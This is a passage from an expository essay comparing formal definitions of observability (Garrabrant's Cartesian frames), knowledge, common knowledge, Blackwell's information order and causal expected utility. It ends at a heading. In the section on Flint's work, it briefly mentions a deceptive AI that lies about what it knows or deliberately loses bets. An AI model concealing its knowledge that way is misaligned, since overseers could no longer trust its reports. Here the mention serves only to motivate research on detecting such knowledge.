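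Under the *conditional policies* definition, for any assignment of options to parts, the agent must have a single option that follows that assignment. Formally, for every function $f: V \to A$ there is an $a_f \in A$ such that $f(v(a_f \cdot e)) \cdot e = a_f \cdot e$ for every $e$, where $v(w)$ is the part containing the world $w$.

The conditional policies definition implies the subset definition, because "$a_0$ in $S$ and $a_1$ elsewhere" is a plan. To prove the converse, we can build a plan one part at a time. Suppose the parts are rain, sun and snow, and the plan assigns them options $a$, $b$ and $c$.

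1. The agent observes sun, so it has an option $d$ that copies $b$ in sun and $c$ otherwise.
2. It also observes rain, so it has an option $p$ that copies $a$ in rain and $d$ otherwise.
3. In any column where $p$ leads to a rainy world, that world is the one $a$ would give, as the plan requires.
4. In any other column, $p$ gives the same world as $d$. If that world is sunny, it is the one $b$ would give, and if it is snowy, it is the one $c$ would give.

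The same method works for any finite number of parts, and Garrabrant's proof is an induction on that number.

If there are infinitely many parts, the construction never finishes, and the two definitions can disagree. Suppose each world has a rainfall in whole millimeters, with no upper limit, and each option is a finite list of the amounts at which the agent will carry an umbrella. A finite list stays finite when one amount is added or removed, so for each amount, the agent observes whether the rainfall is exactly that amount. But the agent has no option for carrying an umbrella at every even amount, because that list is infinite. Garrabrant thought that many of the definitions could be extended to infinite partitions, but didn't pursue this.

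### Splitting the agent by weather

In the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained the other six definitions as variations on one procedure. We take the agent apart according to the partition, put it back together so that it has every conditional policy, and check whether the result is the original agent. It is if the agent already had all those policies; otherwise, the rebuilt agent has extra options.

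The recipe depends on the fact that if $S$ is observable, each column lies entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it. Suppose that in some column $a_0$ leads outside $S$ and $a_1$ leads inside. An agent that observed $S$ would have an option that copies $a_0$ inside $S$ and $a_1$ outside. If that option led into $S$ in this column, it would have to give the same world as $a_0$, which is outside. If it led outside, it would have to give the same world as $a_1$, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions, so an agent can't observe anything it can affect. In the umbrella frame, for example, the agent doesn't observe whether it carries the umbrella.

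The two *additive* definitions use an operation called the product, written $C \mathbin{\&} D$. The environment chooses which of two frames the agent is in, so the agent needs an option ready for each. The rows of the product are pairs of options, and its columns are the columns of both frames. An agent observes $V$ if its frame is a product of frames, one for each part, whose worlds all lie in that part:

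$$C \simeq C_1 \mathbin{\&} \cdots \mathbin{\&} C_n, \quad \text{with every world of } C_i \text{ in } S_i.$$

The constructive version, which Garrabrant calls the *assuming* definition, requires each factor $C_i$ to be $\mathrm{Assume}_{S_i}(C)$, the frame we get by keeping only the columns of $C$ that lie entirely in $S_i$.

If we assume rain, only the first column of the umbrella frame remains, and it has two distinct rows, UR and NR. If we assume sun, the two rows are US and NS. The product of these two smaller frames has 2 × 2 = 4 rows, which are the original four. For the agent who can't check the weather, the same steps also give four rows, but that agent started with two, so it doesn't observe the weather under this definition either.

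The proof that conditional policies imply the assuming definition is similar. Each column lies in exactly one part, so splitting the frame loses no columns. Each row of the product is a plan that assigns an option to each part, and the agent already has an option that follows that plan. Every row of the product therefore duplicates a row already in the frame.

The assuming definition is a special case of the additive one. The additive definition in turn implies the subset definition because, for any two rows of the product, there is a row that combines the $S_1$ component of one with the remaining components of the other, as the subset definition requires. This step also relies on a proof in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) that deleting duplicates doesn't change what an agent can observe.

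### A team whose members have limited power

The two *multiplicative* definitions treat the agent as a team with one member for each part of the partition. Each member is *powerless* outside its own part, which means that in any column where one of its options leads outside that part, all of its options lead to the same world.

The tensor, written $C \otimes D$, combines members into a team. Its rows are again pairs of options, but its columns are more complicated because each member is part of the other's environment. A column of the team's table specifies which column each member faces for every choice the other might make, and both members' tables must give the same world. If $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ and $D = (B, F, \star)$, a column of $C \otimes D$ is a pair of functions $g: A \to F$ and $h: B \to E$ such that $a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a)$ for all $a$ and $b$.

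An agent observes $V$ under the looser multiplicative definition if $C \simeq C_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes C_n$ for some frames such that the agent of each $C_i$ is powerless outside $S_i$. The constructive version requires

$$C_i = \mathrm{Assume}_{S_i}(C) \mathbin{\&} 1_{T_i}.$$

$T_i$ is the set of worlds in $C$'s table that lie outside $S_i$, and $1_{T_i}$ is the frame of a bystander who has only one option, with one column for each of those worlds. In the umbrella example, this gives the following table for the member who decides what to do in rain.

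| Option | Rain | Sun, umbrella carried | Sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in rain | UR | US | NS |
| Don't carry in rain | NR | US | NS |

The member who decides what to do in sun has a matching table with the weather reversed. The team has four pairs of options, and only two columns make both tables agree. In one it rains, and the rain member's choice alone determines the world; in the other it is sunny, and the sun member's choice does. The result is the original frame.

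To show that the multiplicative definitions imply the subset definition, we write the team's options as pairs, with the $S_1$ member's choice first and everyone else's second. To copy $(a_1, b_1)$ in $S_1$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ elsewhere, the team can choose $(a_1, b_2)$. If this option leads into $S_1$, the other members are powerless, so replacing $b_2$ with $b_1$ makes no difference. If it leads outside $S_1$, the $S_1$ member is powerless, so replacing $a_1$ with $a_2$ makes no difference.

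Proving that the assuming definition implies the constructive multiplicative one is harder. The proof has to show that every column in the team's table either comes from the original frame or duplicates one that does.

### Giving the agent control and taking it back

The last two definitions, which Garrabrant calls *internalizing-externalizing*, transfer control over the partition. Internalizing the weather lets the umbrella agent choose it. After we delete duplicates, the frame has one column and four rows: UR, NR, US and NS. Externalizing then returns the weather to the environment but lets the agent keep a separate umbrella choice for each kind of weather, which gives the original four options.

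For the agent who can't check the weather, internalizing produces the same one-column frame. Externalizing then gives this agent four options too, including ones that respond to the weather. The two steps together add an ability the agent lacked before, so the agent doesn't observe the weather.

Formally, internalizing groups together columns that lead to the same part of $V$ as each other under every option. The agent chooses a group along with its option, and the environment commits in advance to one column from each group. Externalizing groups together options that lead to the same part as each other in every column. The environment chooses the group along with a column, and the agent commits in advance to one option from each group. The constructive definition requires that $A$ is empty or

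$$C \simeq \mathrm{External}_V(\mathrm{Internal}_V(C)).$$

The looser version requires only that $A$ is empty or that $C$ is equivalent to the result of applying the round trip to some frame, which need not be $C$ itself.

The proof connects these definitions to the additive ones. After internalizing, each option leads to one fixed part of $V$, so externalizing gives a product with one factor for each part. Conversely, internalizing a product turns the environment's choice among the factors into the agent's choice, and externalizing turns it back into the environment's choice.

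Counting eight definitions somewhat overstates their variety, because the additive, multiplicative and internalizing-externalizing families each contain two versions of one idea. But the three ideas differ considerably, and it isn't obvious in advance that a definition based on a team of partly powerless members should be equivalent to one based on a round trip of control.

### Errors that readers found

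The comments on *Eight Definitions of Observability* record several problems with the proofs. Some were gaps that left the theorem itself unharmed.

- The argument that was supposed to start from the additive definition actually started from the assuming definition, so nothing showed that the additive definition implied any of the others. Garrabrant corrected it.
- One step claimed that two frames matched exactly, up to relabeling, although they had different numbers of options. If an agent has four options, assuming "rain or sun" leaves four rows, whereas the product of assuming rain and assuming sun has sixteen. The frames are the same only after we delete duplicates. A reader proved this for any two observable parts that don't overlap, with help from Shah.
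- The proof for the internalizing-externalizing definitions overlooked partitions with a part that the frame never reaches. The reader suggested filling the gap with a frame that has one option and no columns. That works, because such a frame contains no worlds and leaves any product unchanged.

The hardest gap to close was in the proof that the team's table has no extra columns. The proof must show that, in a rainy world, the rain member faces the same column whatever the sun member chooses. The original argument showed only that the rain member's current option gives the same world each time. It then treated the column as if it were that world, ignoring the rain member's other options. Using an idea from Shah, the reader compared the columns on every option and found that they always matched. The columns are therefore duplicates, and deleting duplicates before the proof begins closes the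 gap.

Two other problems were counterexamples to the theorem as originally stated. If there are no possible worlds and the agent has no options, the subset definition holds because there is nothing to check. But the conditional policies definition requires an option that follows the empty plan, and the agent has none. Garrabrant fixed this by requiring at least one world.

The more interesting counterexample is the *null* frame, which has no options and no columns. For a partition with two parts, null meets the assuming definition, since removing columns from an empty table changes nothing and the product of null with itself is null. Under the constructive multiplicative definition, both team members are also null. A column of the team's table is a pair of functions from the empty set to the empty set, and there is exactly one such pair. The team therefore has one column and no options,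 so it isn't equivalent to null, and null doesn't meet this definition.

Even the two multiplicative definitions disagree about null. The looser one lets us choose the team's members, and null is equivalent to a team made of null and a bystander with one option. That team has no columns, because each would have to specify a column of null for null to face, and null has none.

The reader proposed adding "or $A$ is empty" to the multiplicative definitions, and later confirmed that this repairs the equivalence. The internalizing-externalizing definitions had the clause from the start. They need it because externalizing always leaves an agent with at least one option, so an agent with none can't be recovered afterwards. The clause is less ad hoc than it looks, because it agrees with the subset definition, under which an agent with no options observes everything because there are no pairs of options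 to check. It's also hard to have any intuition about what such an agent observes.

One reader was formalizing Garrabrant's results in *higher-order logic* (HOL), the language of a family of proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof. The reader wanted the frames over $W$ to form a set, but Garrabrant's theory places no limit on how large a frame's set of options can be. If the frames formed a set, each of its subsets could serve as the options of some frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames. Cantor's theorem rules this out, because a set always has more subsets than members. The reader proposed using only finite frames, and Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, having mostly imagined finite cases.

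An error in a related result shows why this kind of checking is useful. An agent *controls* a property if it has an option that guarantees the property and another that prevents it. Garrabrant claimed that, apart from degenerate cases, an agent who can choose between two frames controls only what the agents of those frames already control, and labeled the proof "trivial". In the comments on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample in which one agent can guarantee $x$ but can't prevent it, and another can prevent $x$ but can't guarantee it. Neither controls $x$, but an agent who can choose which of their positions to occupy controls it. Garrabrant deleted the claim. The theorem about observation didn't depend on it.

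### Odd results that all eight definitions share

Because the eight definitions are equivalent, they all give the same awkward results in some cases. A bystander with only one option observes everything, because every conditional policy reduces to that option. An agent who chooses both the weather and whether to carry an umbrella observes neither. Garrabrant argues that if choice is the basic notion, the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. This explains the definitions, but they still differ somewhat from the everyday notion of observing, in which a person who can stop the rain can also see it.

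Garrabrant suggested a weaker condition that "might actually agree with philosophical intuition more". Under this condition, an agent only has to observe a property after we externalize that property. The agent who controls the weather passes, because once the environment determines the weather, the agent can still choose separately whether to carry an umbrella in rain and in sun. The agent who can't check the weather still fails. The weaker condition isn't equivalent to the eight definitions, so the definition that best fits the informal concept may be one the theorem leaves out. The weaker condition doesn't fix the bystander case, though, because the bystander still observes everything.

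What an agent observes also depends on how finely we describe the worlds. Suppose we add to each of the original umbrella worlds a record of which of the four options the agent adopted. "Always carry" and "carry only in rain" now lead to different worlds when it rains, even though the agent carries an umbrella in both. No option can copy "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun, because the record would have to show "always carry" in one case and "never carry" in the other. The agent no longer observes the weather under any of the eight definitions, although it behaves exactly as before. We must decide which details to leave out before we apply any of the definitions, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision.

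Garrabrant also built all eight definitions inside one framework, so their agreement is less striking than the agreement between Church and Turing, who worked independently.

### Approximate observation

Garrabrant connects the additive and multiplicative definitions to two views of learning in decision theory. On the *updateful* view, an agent that sees rain proceeds as if sunny worlds didn't exist. The additive definitions fit this view because each factor is guaranteed that the world will be in its part. On the *updateless* view, the agent keeps all the worlds in mind but becomes the version of itself whose choices affect only the rainy ones. The multiplicative definitions fit this view because each member of the team is powerless outside its part. Since the definitions are equivalent, the two views coincide whenever observation is exact.

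Garrabrant argues that the eight definitions diverge when observation is only approximate. For example, suppose a neighbor can predict what the umbrella agent would do in rain and, on one sunny day in a thousand, gives the agent a present if it would have carried an umbrella in rain. The agent no longer observes the weather under any of the eight definitions. To act like "always carry" in rain and like "never carry" in sun, it would have to carry an umbrella in rain but get no present on that one sunny day, and none of its options does both.

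However, the agent comes very close to observing the weather. On the updateless view, we can describe how close, because the member who decides what to do in rain has a small effect on sunny worlds instead of none. On the updateful view, the assumption of rain removes the neighbor's column, so an agent that sees rain ignores the present when deciding whether to carry the umbrella. An updateless agent would count the present as a small reason to carry it.

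Garrabrant prefers the multiplicative definition for this reason, although it is more complex. But *Eight Definitions of Observability* doesn't define approximate observation, so it leaves open how to relax the additive and multiplicative definitions. This matters in practice because even a weather forecast that is wrong one day in a hundred fails all eight definitions.

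## Do the definitions of knowledge agree?

Some of them do. Two standard definitions of what a person knows are equivalent when there are finitely many possible worlds, and so are two definitions of what makes one source of information better than another. Three definitions of common knowledge agree in the models economists usually use, but not in more general ones. Definitions of knowledge for physical systems and for language models disagree even about simple cases.

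### Partitions and operators

Suppose someone tosses two coins, so there are four possible worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT. Ann sees only the first coin. Game theorists usually follow Robert Aumann and describe her knowledge with a partition, much like the one in Garrabrant's account of observation. Worlds that Ann can't tell apart go in the same cell, so her cells are {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. An *event* is a set of worlds, and Ann knows an event in a given world if the event contains that world's whole cell. In HH and HT, she knows that there is at least one head. In TH she doesn't, because she can't rule out TT.

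Logicians start instead with an operator $K$, which turns each event $E$ into the event $K(E)$ that Ann knows $E$. Samet (2010), in *S5 knowledge without partitions*, gives three axioms for it, which generate the logic called S5:

- $K(E) \subseteq E$. Whatever Ann knows is true.
- $K(E \cap F) = K(E) \cap K(F)$. Ann knows two things together exactly when she knows each of them.
- $\neg K(E) = K(\neg K(E))$. If Ann doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't.

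They also imply that if Ann knows something, she knows that she knows it.

The operator is easy to derive from the partition. If $E$ is "at least one head", then $K(E)$ is {HH, HT}. Ann does not know $E$ in TH or TT. Those two worlds form a cell, so in both of them she knows that she does not know $E$, as the last axiom requires.

To recover Ann's cell in a given world from the events she knows there, we keep only the worlds that belong to every one of those events. In HH she knows {HH, HT}, the two events that add one more world to it, and the event containing all four worlds. Only HH and HT belong to all of these events, so they make up her first cell.

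This works for any S5 operator on finitely many worlds. Suppose world $v$ is in the set we get from world $w$. Whatever Ann knows in $w$, she knows that she knows, so she also knows it in $v$. Whatever she doesn't know in $w$, she knows that she doesn't know, so she doesn't know it in $v$ either. The two worlds therefore give the same set, so the sets can't partly overlap. By the second axiom, Ann knows the set, so she knows every event that contains it, as the partition definition requires.

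Without the last axiom, the sets need not form a partition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains. For example, someone might always notice when an alarm is ringing but, when it is silent, be unable to tell whether it is ringing. This person's set is {ringing} in the world where the alarm is ringing and {ringing, silent} in the world where it is silent.

The two approaches are equivalent if there are finitely many events or if every set of worlds is an event. Samet showed that they can differ otherwise, although the economist John Geanakoplos had called them "completely equivalent" in 1994. Suppose the worlds are the whole numbers, positive and negative, and Ann can learn the remainder when the hidden number is divided by any number she chooses. She knows an event if finitely many remainders guarantee it. This operator satisfies all three axioms, and Ann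 never knows whether the number is positive, because any finite set of remainders she learns fits both positive and negative numbers. But any two different numbers leave different remainders for some divisor, so each cell of her partition would have to contain a single number. She would then know whether the number was positive, so no partition can represent her knowledge.

This matters beyond contrived examples with strange sets. If events correspond to sentences, there are only countably many of them, but an infinite set of worlds has uncountably many subsets, so some of those subsets are not events.

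Both definitions also wrongly imply that anyone who knows $E$ knows everything that follows from $E$. A person who knows the axioms of arithmetic would then know every theorem, which no actual person does.

### When is one source of information better than another?

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that two definitions of when one source of information is at least as good as another are equivalent. Under the practical definition, source Y is at least as good as source X if every decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with Y, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. Under the structural definition, Y is at least as good as X if X is a *garbling* of Y, meaning that we could produce X's signals by adding noise to Y's signals without looking at the world again.

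Suppose Y says whether it will rain and is right 80% of the time, in rain and in sun alike. X does the same with 70% accuracy. To turn Y into X, roll a die and reverse Y's forecast on a six. The result is right with probability

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.7.$$

Anyone who has Y can therefore roll the die and then do whatever they would have done with X, so they never have a reason to prefer X. The same method can't turn X into Y, because we would have to reverse the forecast with probability −1/4.

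It is harder to prove that if source Y is better than source X for everyone, then Y can be garbled into X. We can write each source as a table showing the probability of each signal in each state of the world. The tables we can get by garbling Y form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. If X's table is outside this set, a flat surface separates it from the set, so we can choose weights that give X's entries a higher weighted sum than those of any garbling of Y. We then set up a decision problem with one action for each of X's signals, and use the weights, divided by the probabilities of the states, as payoffs. Someone who takes the action matching X's signal does better than anyone could with Y, because every way of acting on Y's signals is itself a garbling of Y.

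Garbling never increases mutual information, and here Y carries about 0.28 bits of information about the weather and X about 0.12. But a source with higher mutual information isn't always better in Blackwell's sense. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example, which we restate in medical terms. A patient has disease A, disease B or a harmless condition that needs no treatment. Each disease has its own drug, and the doctor can give only one. The table shows the share of all patients in each category.

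| Test result | Harmless | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 negative | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Test 1 positive | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Test 2 negative | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Test 2 positive | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Test 2 has more than twice as much mutual information with the patient's condition as test 1, 0.656 bits against 0.311. But a doctor using test 1 can cure half of all patients, by giving drug A after a negative result and drug B after a positive one, while a doctor using test 2 can cure at most 3/8. Much of test 2's information is about who has the harmless condition, which makes no difference to the treatment. If the doctor only had to say whether a patient's condition was harmless, test 2 would be better, with 7/8 of answers correct against 5/8 for test 1.

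Rauh and colleagues mistakenly add that test 2 has at least as much mutual information as test 1 whatever the mix of patients. If half the patients have disease A and half have disease B, test 1 has about 0.46 bits and test 2 about 0.19. Their proof uses an equality that holds only for the original mix. The general point still holds because, as they note, others had already found pairs of sources where one has more mutual information under every mix but isn't better in Blackwell's sense.

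Mutual information couldn't have matched Blackwell's definition, because it gives every source a number and so ranks any two sources for a given mix of patients, while Blackwell's definition leaves many pairs unranked, including these two tests. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes a looser kind of garbling that ranks more pairs, and gives several decision-theoretic characterizations of it.

### Three definitions of common knowledge

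Something is *common knowledge* in a group if, roughly, it is out in the open. There are three main ways to define this.

- *Iterated*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever.
- *Fixed-point*: common knowledge of $E$ is the largest event $X$ such that $X$ holds exactly when everyone knows both $E$ and $X$.
- *Shared situation*: the people are in a situation, such as hearing an announcement together, that makes both $E$ and the situation itself evident to all of them.

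Suppose Bob joins Ann and learns how many heads there are, but not which coins they are on. Both coins land heads. Ann and Bob each know that there is at least one head, and each knows that the other knows. But Ann can't rule out HT. In HT, Bob would know only that there was one head, so he couldn't rule out TH. In TH, Ann would see tails and think that there might be no heads. So Ann doesn't know that Bob knows that she knows, and the iterated definition isn't met at the third level.

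The fixed-point definition gives the same answer. If we start with all four worlds and repeatedly keep only those where everyone knows that there is at least one head and that the actual world is in the current set, we get {HH, HT}, then {HH}, then the empty set. If someone announces to both that there is at least one head, this rules out TT, and the fact becomes common knowledge under all three definitions.

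In partition models, the iterated and fixed-point definitions always agree, because a person who knows each of infinitely many facts also knows them all together. If every level of "everyone knows" holds, then everyone knows that every level holds, which makes the iterated version a fixed point. Any other fixed point implies every level, so the iterated version is the largest. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proves a similar equivalence for a version of common knowledge that people can acquire at different times.

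In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), the logician Jon Barwise argued that, "contrary to accepted wisdom", no two of the three definitions are equivalent, and that the fixed-point definition is the best analysis of the informal concept. He thought the iterated definition matches the fixed-point one only under assumptions that are false for knowledge, though not so implausible for merely having information.

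Later work supports him by dropping the principle about infinitely many facts. Suppose a quantity is exactly 0 and we can measure it as precisely as we like, but never perfectly. For every $n$, some measurement guarantees that the quantity is within $1/n$ of 0. No single measurement guarantees all of these facts, because together they imply that the quantity is exactly 0. If knowing something means having a piece of evidence that guarantees it, we can know each of these facts without knowing that all of them are true.

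Van Benthem and Sarenac use this account of knowledge in *The Geometry of Knowledge* to construct a model where every level of "everyone knows" holds at one point. But every piece of evidence one of the agents has there is also compatible with nearby points where some level fails. That agent therefore doesn't know that all the levels hold, so the iterated version is not a fixed point. Van Benthem and Sarenac admit that it remains to be seen whether the model, which is based on pairs of fractions, has any deeper meaning for actual information.

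Lismont (1995), in *Common Knowledge*, gets a similar result by allowing people to know two things separately without knowing them together. In this model the worlds are the numbers from −2 to 2, and an artificial rule determines what people know in each world. The first level of knowledge holds between −1.5 and 1.5, the next between −1.25 and 1.25, and so on, so all the finite levels hold between −1 and 1. But by the same rule, the worlds where everyone knows that all these levels hold are only those between −0.5 and 0.5. Repeating the process eventually leaves no worlds.

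### Common knowledge from a shared situation

The third definition is harder to compare because people formalize a shared situation in different ways. In van Benthem and Sarenac's models, the obvious formalization is evidence that both agents accept, which is equivalent to the fixed-point definition. Van Benthem and Sarenac also suggest a stronger notion, but it makes sense only in models with a special structure.

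The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969), required a single state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe the fact and to believe that the others have the same reason. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, argues that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Bob is watching whether Alice keeps enough money in an account. He can't settle whether the balance will eventually stay high enough, because it might always dip again. But he can settle the stronger claim that it dips at most twice and then stays high enough, changing his mind only a limited number of times. Someone else might rely on a different claim, that it dips at most five times.

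People can therefore have different good reasons for the same belief, and different reasons again at each level of "everyone has reason to believe", with no way to combine them all. On Namachivayam's account, a shared reason implies the fixed-point version, which implies the iterated one, but the reverse implications can fail.

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, defend Lewis's definition with a case from the philosopher Harvey Lederman where it holds and the iterated definition fails. Two people on a game show see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, which the hosts then replace with one whose mast is 300 cm tall. It seems completely public that the new mast is taller than 100 cm, but nobody can judge height exactly. If the margin of error is 10 cm, each thinks the mast might look 290 cm tall to the other, who might then think it looks 280 cm tall to the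 first, and so on. After about twenty steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they don't have iterated common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. They can still have reason to believe that it is, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on, because having a reason to believe something doesn't require ruling out every alternative.

This case doesn't isolate the effect of the shared basis, because Lewis's definition is also about what people have reason to believe, whereas the iterated one is about what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that Lewis's conditions imply the iterated version if they are written in terms of knowledge. Bozdag and Roy also assume that the players' shared view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions. Lederman (2017) describes publicity in *Uncommon Knowledge* as people's minds being open to one another, whether or not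 the chain of knowledge continues. If that is the informal concept, neither the iterated definition nor any definition equivalent to it captures the concept.

### Knowledge in a physical system

All of these definitions start with agents and a list of possible worlds, but the AI safety researcher Alex Flint wanted one that doesn't. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means, in terms of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in a region of a closed system. The question was motivated partly by concern about deception. A deceptive AI might lie about what it knew or deliberately lose bets about it, so if a robot vacuum cleaner had built a detailed model of human psychology, Flint would want to find out by looking inside it.

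The series considers four definitions, and Flint gives a counterexample to each.

Under the resemblance definition, knowledge accumulates in a region if the region comes to look more like the rest of the system. A paper map of a coastline fits this definition, but the same map stored on a computer does not, because its zeros and ones look nothing like a coast.

Under the mutual information definition, knowledge accumulates in a region if the region's mutual information with its surroundings increases. This covers the computer, but it also includes far too much. If a computer uses a camera to find an object, light from the object also hits the computer's case and leaves tiny traces there, so the case, or a rock nearby, gains information about the object's location.

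The definition of knowledge as *mutual information in a digital layer* counts only information in high-level states whose behavior can be predicted without reference to the underlying physics, such as a computer's zeros and ones. It probably excludes the rock. But by this definition, a video camera that records constantly would accumulate much more knowledge than a person, even though the person can build models from what they see and act on them.

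*Effect on action.* Under this definition, knowledge accumulates if an entity's actions become more closely fitted to its particular environment. This correctly excludes the rock and the camera. But it also excludes an accurate map of a coastline drawn by a ship's crew if the ship sinks before anyone uses the map, even though knowledge seems to have accumulated before it was lost.

Combining the definitions doesn't help much. Mutual information wrongly includes the rock, and effect on action wrongly excludes the ship, so requiring both still excludes the ship and accepting either still includes the rock. Flint wants something in between, which he describes as information that is ready for action, but the series doesn't define it.

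Readers raised several objections to *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021). One accepted that a rock has knowledge if considered in enough physical detail. Another doubted that any good definition could be independent of goals. Flint agreed that knowledge exists relative to a goal, but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe.

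A third reader proposed measuring how much a region shortens the shortest program that outputs the fact in question, but then noticed that this measure is, on average, close to ordinary mutual information, so it has the same problem with the rock. It also ignores how long the program takes to run. Blackwell's definition wouldn't help either. If the key is fixed, an encrypted file and the original are relabelings of each other, so each is a garbling of the other and they count as equally good. The theorem ignores how hard it is to decrypt the file, and a similar difficulty is much of what makes the traces in the rock useless.

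### What does a language model know?

Language models make Flint's question practical, because researchers can look inside them. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned several philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a language model could meet, and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief: it should be accurate, it should be coherent, it should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it.

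In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of knowledge on the same models and questions. For each question, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activity. Across three open-weight models, knowledge measured from internal activity was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than knowledge measured from outputs. For some questions, the internal scores ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

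A single clear disagreement is enough to show that these definitions are not equivalent. It's less clear which is right. The classifier learns from labeled answers, so it may be picking up information that the model contains but never uses. Or the model may know the answer but be unable to express it. Herrmann and Levinstein's last requirement would help to distinguish these cases, but testing it means changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether its behavior changes too.

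## Do the definitions of expected utility agree?

The causal definitions of expected utility mostly agree. Decision theorists usually hold that a rational person picks the act with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They have proposed several causal formulas, which are meant to measure what an act would bring about, and these are equivalent under certain assumptions about counterfactuals and chance. Richard Jeffrey's older formula measures how good the news would be that one had done the act. It matches the causal formulas in many ordinary cases, but not in Newcomb's problem.

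### Three causal formulas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail. The student mistakenly treats passing as settled, when studying affects it. Each causal formula avoids this mistake in a different way. Below, $P$ is the agent's degree of belief and $V$ measures how much the agent values something.

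Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. They used the probability of a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would happen if the agent did something. Writing $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S$ for "if the agent did $A$, $S$ would be the case", their formula is

$$U(A) = \sum_S P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S)\,V(AS).$$

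Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid unexplained counterfactuals. His formula separates the factors outside the agent's influence, with $K$ as a full specification of them, from the factors $C$ that the agent may influence:

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K) \sum_C P(C \mid AK)\,V(ACK).$$

David Lewis, whose definition of common knowledge appeared earlier, used *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the agent's present choice does or doesn't affect each thing the agent cares about. With $K$ as a dependency hypothesis and $V(AK)$ as the expected value given both $A$ and $K$, the formula in Lewis (1981), *Causal Decision Theory*, is

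$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(AK).$$

Suppose a student can study or go to a party. They think there is a 20% chance that they would pass either way, a 50% chance that they would pass only if they studied, and a 30% chance that they would fail either way. Passing has a utility of 10, and the party has a utility of 1. Gibbard and Harper's formula uses the probability that they would pass if they studied, which is 0.7, so studying has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Going to the party has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3. Lewis's formula also gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for studying and 0.2 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 3 for the party. Skyrms's formula gives the same values if the factors outside the student's influence divide up the cases in the same way.

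### Lewis's argument that these are one theory

Lewis thought the causal theories had "more in common than meets the eye". His argument starts by building each dependency hypothesis out of counterfactuals, with one counterfactual for each option. His example is a cat, Bruce, whom he can brush, stroke or leave alone, and who might purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. Each of the three options has three results, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses. One is that Bruce wouldn't purr whatever Lewis did, which means the lack of purring is outside Lewis's influence.

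The rest of the proof, which Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out in full, takes three steps.

1. The counterfactual $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S$ is true exactly when one of the hypotheses that include it is true. Its probability is therefore the total probability of those hypotheses.
2. Given $A$ and one of those hypotheses, $S$ is certain. Given $A$ and any other hypothesis, $S$ is impossible. So $P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S) = \sum_K P(K)\,P(S \mid AK)$.
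3. Putting this into Gibbard and Harper's formula and adding up over $S$ first gives Lewis's formula.

The last step assumes that the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about, so that also learning $K$ wouldn't change the value. We can mostly ensure this by describing states in enough detail. The first two steps rest on a more controversial assumption, that for every act there is a fact about what would happen if the agent did it.

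Lewis rejected this assumption because of cases like coin tosses. In Gallow's example, you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If nobody tosses the coin, perhaps it is true neither that it would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails. Both counterfactuals then have probability 0, so the bet's expected utility is 0, the same as declining it. Lewis instead used counterfactuals about chances. It is true that if someone tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be 1/2, and this gives the bet its proper value of −$99.50. When every such chance is 0 or 1, Lewis's version reduces to Gibbard and Harper's.

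Skyrms's factors might be more detailed than Lewis's hypotheses, but Gallow proves that the extra detail doesn't change an act's expected utility if each specification of the factors, together with the act, fixes the chances and the agent's beliefs follow those chances. Splitting a hypothesis into finer ones then leaves each act's value the same in every finer hypothesis, so the weighted average doesn't change.

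### Where Lewis and Sobel part

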